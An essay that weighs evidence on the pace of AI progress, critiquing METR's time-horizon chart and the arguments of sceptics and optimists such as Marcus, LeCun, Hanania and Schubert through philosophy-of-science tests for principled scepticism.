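The 80% time horizon can stall for a while and then jump. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success on METR's test. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at 80%. So a slow few months at OpenAI are weak evidence that reliability has stopped improving. They are better evidence that companies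 can't yet hand most of their work to AI without checking it, which matters more to an employer.

Naam allowed for vague requests and faulty tools, but changes in what researchers delegate, which OpenAI warned about, could also hide an improvement. If researchers give agents harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat. Google's figure covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

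A company could check for this by saving a set of real tasks and giving the same set to each new model. It could also time its own specialists on a random sample of those tasks. METR could then time the same specialists on METR's tasks, and the remaining gap would show how much harder real work is for AI.

### How far to trust the time-horizon chart

Naam and the forecasters he criticises both start from METR's chart, so errors in the chart affect them both. METR normally takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had completed, where METR had estimated the time.

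The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time horizons take to double would not change. A sceptic therefore has good grounds to doubt that a model can do 16 hours of work, but needs a different argument to show that the trend is wrong.

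One such argument would be that the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test whether METR had timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks. If it had, the longest tasks would take an ordinary programmer longer than METR thinks. Recent models would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true trend would be steeper, which would support the optimists.

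The scarcity of long tasks is a more serious problem for interpreting the latest results. The Decoder objected in 2025 that METR's test covers only 14 samples. The objection makes sense only for the long tasks, which determine how the best models score, because the test had 66 of the shortest tasks alone. METR added more long tasks in January 2026, but within months the leading models had become too capable for these to measure well too. On 20 November METR published a new evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

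Even if METR's chart were perfectly accurate, it wouldn't support the most common interpretation of it, that AI able to replace most workers will arrive within five years. Many people took the trend as confirmation of this when METR first published it in 2025. Second Thoughts replied that the study offered little evidence about it, and that the evidence it did offer counted against the most aggressive forecasts of the time. Predicting that AI will replace workers because it can complete longer test tasks requires an assumption about how well the test represents the job, and METR's chart contains no data on that.

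## Telling principled scepticism from contrarianism

Two people may both expect AI progress to be slow, but for different reasons. A principled sceptic has stated reasons for doubt and can describe in advance the evidence that would change their mind. A contrarian opposes a view because other people hold it, so their position moves in the opposite direction to majority opinion. Either could turn out to be right, so we can't tell them apart by their conclusion.

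Suppose many people become more optimistic about AI in a month with no new public evidence. A principled sceptic would keep the same view, or move slightly towards theirs in case they know something. A contrarian would become more sceptical. That reaction makes sense only if the crowd is wrong more often than right on such questions, and few people who go against the crowd have kept the records to show that it is.

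Optimists have a matching fault, which is to let their expectations rise and fall with the enthusiasm of the people around them, whatever the evidence. Both faults depend on the company a person keeps. Expecting slow progress is a dissenting view at an AI company but an ordinary one among economists, so a sceptic there may just be conforming, while an optimist who forecasts AGI by 2028 may be the contrarian.

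### Organised scepticism and denialism

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton named organised scepticism as one of four norms of science. Under this norm, scientists hold back judgement until they have the facts, and apply the same logical and empirical standards to every claim. The scepticism is organised because refereeing and replication make scientists check one another even when they would rather not. Another norm, universalism, forbids accepting or rejecting a claim because of who made it.

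The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes her own work in much the same way. When The Algorithmic Bridge praised her as one of the best AI sceptics, she replied that she thinks of herself as an AI scientist, whose job is to test claims, "especially one's own". METR (2026) did this with the chart optimists cite most, pointing out that none of the chart's tasks involve going back and forth with a person. If a model had a three-year horizon, we couldn't tell from the chart whether it could do someone's job alone for three years or would need a manager's usual feedback.

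Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee described the opposite of organised scepticism in a 2009 article on denialism about matters such as smoking and AIDS. Denialists blame the consensus on a conspiracy, rely on fake experts, pick the evidence that suits them, demand more than research can deliver, and misrepresent what others say. The definition applies only where there is a scientific consensus to deny, and there is none about how fast AI will progress, so it is usually wrong to call sceptics about its pace denialists.

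Still, these are bad ways to argue about anything, and optimists use them too. Someone who posts only a model's failures is cherry-picking, and so is someone who posts only its best demonstrations. A sceptic who won't take AI seriously until it stops making mistakes is demanding too much, as is an optimist who won't consider a slowdown without proof that progress will stop.

### Moving the goalposts

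After AI passes a test, sceptics often decide that the test didn't show much. Optimists call this moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are right. But some tests do measure the wrong thing, and people may find this out only when a machine passes.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested a way to tell the difference. He noticed that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failed prediction. They keep its central claims and adjust other assumptions. Lakatos called a series of adjustments progressive if it predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if it only protects the theory from facts already known.

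In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both proposals were fair adjustments because astronomers could search for the planets, even though the second was wrong. Proposing a planet that no telescope could ever detect would only have protected the theory.

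In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the exam measures the wrong thing, because lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. That could have been an excuse, but it can be tested, because it implies that models that pass will still do badly at legal work the exam doesn't cover, such as finding real cases that support an argument. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools built on language models and found that they gave false information on between 17% and 33% of queries. The objection held up for the tools of 2024, but it would need to be tested again on today's models.

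Mathematics shows how the same move can go wrong. Imagine a sceptic who said in 2024 that AI reasoned too badly to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. When AI reaches a gold-medal score in July 2025, the sceptic says that contest problems have known solutions and that AI won't solve open ones. When AI solves an Erdős problem more or less alone in January 2026, the sceptic says that the problem was obscure, that nobody had tried very hard to solve it, and that AI won't help to crack a famous one. If AI then helps to crack the Riemann Hypothesis, the sceptic says that mathematics is only symbol manipulation and never counted.

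The first two revisions made predictions that could be checked, as the Vulcan hypothesis did, and both predictions failed. Lakatos would call a view that keeps failing like this degenerating, even if the person who holds it is honest. The last revision predicts nothing, so it does move the goalposts. The sceptic could repair it by naming something a symbol manipulator still won't be able to do by a given date.

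Optimists face the same choice when a forecast fails. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. An optimist might answer that AI can read the scans but regulation limits its use. If so, countries with looser rules should employ fewer radiologists, and the optimist should check whether they do.

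### Five tests

Readers can apply these tests to what someone has published, without guessing at their character.

| Test | A sceptic passes by | An optimist passes by |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason | Saying why progress should slow | Saying why progress should continue, and what could stop it |
| Evidence named in advance | Naming a result that would raise their estimate | Naming a result or a missed date that would lower it |
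| Equal scrutiny | Checking a report of AI's failure as hard as a report of success | Checking a record score as hard as a disappointing study |
| Agreement with the majority | Accepting gains that the evidence supports | Accepting limits that the evidence supports |
| New predictions after a surprise | Saying what AI will still fail to do | Saying what should happen before the new date |

Both sides have published their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect slow effects because AI's abilities affect society through a long causal chain, and AI does good or harm only once people deploy it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. That reason is clear, and the forecast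 can be checked after ten years. But an optimist could use it to dismiss any particular obstacle without studying it.

A sceptic doesn't always need a mechanism. Someone who says that most technologies have spread slowly is using a base rate, which is legitimate evidence by itself, so the first test can't show whether they are principled or contrarian.

Narayanan passed the second test by saying that a general personal assistant that worked out of the box would change his assessment. Zvi, in *AI #197*, objects to fixed lists of what AI will do, because AI gains abilities that nobody was considering. He may well be right, but every surprise confirms that view and a year without any couldn't refute it, so an optimist who relies on it should say how many surprises to expect. The test is inconclusive for a forecaster whose only named evidence is decades away.

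The best example of equal scrutiny comes from sceptics. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and some of them moved towards the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might not have understood the thesis, which never depended on how good one model was. Zvi, who expects very fast progress, did something similar when he judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

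A sceptic's agreement with the majority is stronger evidence that they aren't a contrarian when the point they concede helps the other side. Admitting in 2026 that AI writes grammatical English is little evidence, because it doesn't weaken the sceptic's case.

The last test can take years. Lakatos thought that nobody could tell at once whether a line of research was degenerating, and that people could reasonably stick with one that had fallen behind as long as they admitted its record. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used METR's trend to support short timelines. In 2026 the author added, "It looks like I was wrong!" and left the original argument in place.

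Failing a test doesn't make someone a contrarian. They may just be careless, or stubborn about a view they reached honestly.

### Hanania on improvement and transformation

Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world, though people often treat them as one. He thinks the first has come true, and notes how often AI has done things people said it never would. He doubts the second because he sees so little disruption. He does well on agreement with the majority, because he accepts the fast improvement that is his opponents' main evidence.

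But the absence of disruption so far doesn't explain why disruption should stay away, which Narayanan and Kapoor's causal chain would. It is also weak evidence for either side over the other, since both expected a fairly normal economy at this stage. If the AI Futures Project's view gave an 85% chance of no visible disruption by late 2026, and the normal-technology view gave 98%, the likelihood ratio in favour of normal technology would be only 1.15.

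*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that a technology can spread gradually and still be fundamentally different from earlier ones. The journalist Derek Thompson says the difference would be self-improvement, since cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. This supports the optimists' case only if AI can improve itself to that extent, which the two sides dispute.

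In a later post, Hanania says that people on his side prefer market indicators, while their opponents listen to the industry. A critic called Mouthy Infidel had pointed him to three measures that show exponential growth, including METR's, and Hanania answered with Naam's chart of real work. The chart is relevant evidence, but it should get the same checks as METR's measure. The gap it shows depends a good deal on Naam's choice of an 80% success rate. Market indicators also have to count in both directions, so if a fall in AI shares supports the view that AI is a normal technology, the long rise before it was evidence against that view.

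### Marcus on imminent AGI

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI helped the companies they feared, by giving them free publicity and helping to convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He may be right about these effects, but they don't show that AGI is far away, since even a true warning can backfire.

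His evidence about pace is a list of language models' failings, which he drafted in the summer of 2025 and included with the essay. The models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. They made things up, had no stable picture of the world and coped badly with unfamiliar situations. He couldn't believe that all such problems would be solved within two or three years. Anyone can check these reasons, so he does well on the first two tests. He also says that his view is no longer a minority view, and he kept it as more people came to share it, which a contrarian wouldn't have done.

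Parts of the list are outdated. Marcus saw no evidence that AI could compete with human scientists and technologists except at menial work such as autocomplete for coding. He has since praised Mythos's coding, and Claude has done much of the work on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. An updated list would show how much these results have changed his views.

Marcus's list is strongest as an argument if AGI requires solving every problem on it. If there were eight independent problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all eight would be only 17%. In practice, one advance might solve several. And an AI that could automate AI research would matter enormously even if it still misread clocks, so Marcus also needs to show that the problems on his list would prevent AI from automating that research.

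Bad chess can count against a language model's general intelligence even if good chess is only weak evidence for it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and hardly anyone now takes that as a sign of general intelligence. But suppose a generally intelligent system would follow the rules of chess with probability 0.95, and a narrower one with probability 0.6. Following the rules then favours general intelligence by only 1.6 to 1, while breaking them counts against it by 8 to 1. Marcus can therefore give failures more weight than passes, but he still has to give passes some weight.

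In November, Marcus (2026) turned to the industry's finances in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He had predicted in 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead, price wars would follow and profits would be scarce, and he can fairly claim credit for much of that. He also admits that high valuations lasted far longer than he expected, and that his sense that the end is near "could once again be wrong". But he then says nobody will be surprised if AI-written code caused a large Microsoft outage. He offers no evidence for this, and he is unlikely to accept a similar guess from an AI company.

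He takes falling share prices, including Nvidia's 29% drop in six months, as signs of a bursting bubble. He traces the falls partly to upheaval at Nvidia and in politics, neither of which has much to do with how good the models are. Even a crash wouldn't settle how fast AI is improving, because companies can lose money while their models get better. But it would affect future progress, since companies with less money would train fewer large models.

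### LeCun on language models

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are a dead end. He left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works and predict the results of actions.

凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a talk Yann LeCun gave in Seoul that October. He said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it.

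He also compares how much data children and models learn from. According to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 115 terabytes in total.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. If 99% of it is repetition, only about one terabyte is new. People born blind see none of it and still learn how objects behave. At best, the argument shows that text alone is a poor way to learn about the world, and companies already train models on images and video too.

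LeCun gives a reason for his scepticism and names developments readers can watch for, such as household robots and cars that drive anywhere. He also accepts that language models are good at code and mathematics. But his argument is about the method, not the pace of progress. If he is right and world models succeed quickly, AI could progress very fast without language models.

His argument has changed over time. In 2023 he gave talks in which he supposed that each token has some chance e of taking an answer off course, so that an answer of n tokens is right with probability

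(1 − e)^n

If e were 1 in 10,000, a 100,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Models now write very long programs and proofs, partly because they can check and repair their work.

With his newer argument, LeCun can account for this success and still predict that language models will struggle with the physical world, so the argument passes Lakatos's test for now. But few people in 2023 would have called a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a predictable sequence. If a task counts as "predictable" whenever a language model masters it, the claim can never fail. He could avoid this by rating how predictable tasks are before models attempt them.

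### Schubert on epistemic conservatism

Many sceptics say that beliefs about revolutionary technology should rest on solid trends, and that hunches and long chains of argument aren't enough. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert (2026) calls this epistemic conservatism and argues that it no longer favours long timelines.

Schubert accepts that it once did. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast, the Bio Anchors report, compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2052, but its dates varied by decades depending on which biological process it used as the yardstick. Today METR measures what AI can do, and revenue shows what people will pay for it. Schubert thinks very long timelines now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that those who expect this have the burden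 of proof. He grants that METR's tasks are unusually well defined, and that technical obstacles or politics could still break the trend.

Schubert is less careful with a survey that seems to contradict his view. Economists who were asked to assume very rapid AI progress by 2030 still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force instead of about 61%. Schubert suspected that they hadn't thought much about the subject. In the comments, Kevin Kuruc replied that the survey seemed to have chosen economists who work on it, and that 3.5% might be double the growth they would expect without AI. Jacob Peacock noted that the American participation rate had stayed between 58% and 67% since the 1940s, so 55% would be a big change. The survey therefore contradicted Schubert's view less than he thought.

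Yarrow Bouchard made the strongest objection in the comments, which was that growing revenue would also fit an investment bubble, or useful tools that never lead to AGI. Bouchard argued that a trend without a causal explanation gives no reason to expect more of the same, just as a car that speeds up for a few seconds won't go on to pass the speed of light. Another commenter, JoshYou, replied that Anthropic's growth was close to unprecedented. Software companies' growth usually slows sharply as they get bigger, but Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter when it was already making billions.

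Both have a point. According to JoshYou, Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would exceed the world economy, roughly $110 trillion, before the end of 2029. Everyone must therefore expect the trend to break, and the useful question is how large the company will be when it does. But Bouchard's refusal to extrapolate without a causal theory is too strict. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. A sceptic who expects revenue to level off at a particular point also needs to explain why.

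Epistemic conservatism doesn't determine which trend to extend. World economic growth of about 3% a year is a much older trend than the one in AI revenue, and extending it gives a fairly ordinary 2035. Schubert is right that sceptics can no longer dismiss short timelines as speculation, but he hasn't shown that short timelines are the cautious default.

Bouchard also quotes Witkin, who says of METR's chart that "the proper update is zero". That would require a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If horizons had been stuck at four minutes since 2023, sceptics would surely have cited the flat line. Anyone who would have done so has to give the rise some weight.

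Michael Goff, another commenter, said that progress had far exceeded his expectations, but that he remained partly sceptical because "AGI" is vague and its meaning keeps changing. David Mathers suggested defining AGI by whether AI could replace human labour if no regulation prevented it. Ben West gave sceptics credit for mostly having updated, "or at least claimed that they never actually believed in long timelines". Nobody can check that last claim unless the sceptic had made a dated forecast.

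### Motives and arguments

People often try to win these arguments by explaining why the other side believes what it does. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November LeCun accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating AI's dangers to get open models banned and stay in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never called for such a ban. But even if LeCun were right about the motive, he would still have to show that the dangers are exaggerated. Amodei's supporters could just as easily say that LeCun criticises language models because his company is building an alternative.

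Motives are also easy to find on any side. Hanania's post defending the view of AI as a normal technology carried an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers. Had he argued for fast progress, someone would have attributed his view to the sponsor.

Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people reach for historical comparisons in uncertain times partly because the stories they choose end well. The Cold War arms race, for example, didn't end in nuclear war. A sceptic who compares AI to electricity therefore has good reason to look for less comforting comparisons too, though this doesn't show that the comparison with electricity is wrong.

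Calling LeCun or Marcus a contrarian would also diagnose the person, and it wouldn't refute their arguments. Whether a commentator is a contrarian matters only when readers can't judge the argument themselves and have to rely on the commentator's word. If a commentator would say progress is slow whatever happened, their saying so is no evidence that it is. Their argument may still be sound, and a reader who can follow it should judge it on its merits.

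### What a group gains from stubborn dissenters

Even unreasonable dissent might be useful. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue a less promising theory. Suppose ten research teams would have a 60% chance of reaching some goal if they all worked on language models. If two of them switched to world models, those two would have a 20% chance and the remaining eight would have a 58% chance. The overall chance of reaching the goal would then rise from 60% to about 66%, assuming the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

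Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a computer model. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, try whichever they think is better, and learn from each other's results. If everyone sees every result immediately, a run of unlucky results can make them all abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman compares this to research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

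Groups in the model did better if their members shared results less widely or began with stubborn opinions, because they kept testing both methods for longer. But when members shared less and were also stubborn, the disagreement lasted too long and the groups did worse. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two methods were nearly equally good.

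Stubbornness helps in Zollman's model because stubborn scientists keep producing evidence. LeCun produces evidence by building world models, and a critic can produce it by testing METR's methods. A columnist who repeats that AI has hit a wall produces none, and neither does an optimist who posts that AGI is near. The benefit also disappears if dissenters never accept any result, or if plenty of people are already working on their idea.

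A person can work on an idea they expect to fail, so Kitcher's argument doesn't justify believing something against the evidence. In the example above, the two teams should put their approach's chance of success at 20%, but they still have a selfish reason to continue. If the teams pursuing an approach are equally likely to get the credit for its success, each of the two has a 10% chance of getting it, compared with 6% if all ten teams work on language models.

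Perhaps some people can't work for years on an idea without believing in it. LeCun kept working on neural networks when most of his field had lost interest, and the field eventually benefited. His confidence may have helped him carry on, but that didn't make it good evidence for anyone else. A government that asks researchers how soon AI will transform the economy needs the probability the evidence supports, even if believing a higher one would make the researchers work harder.
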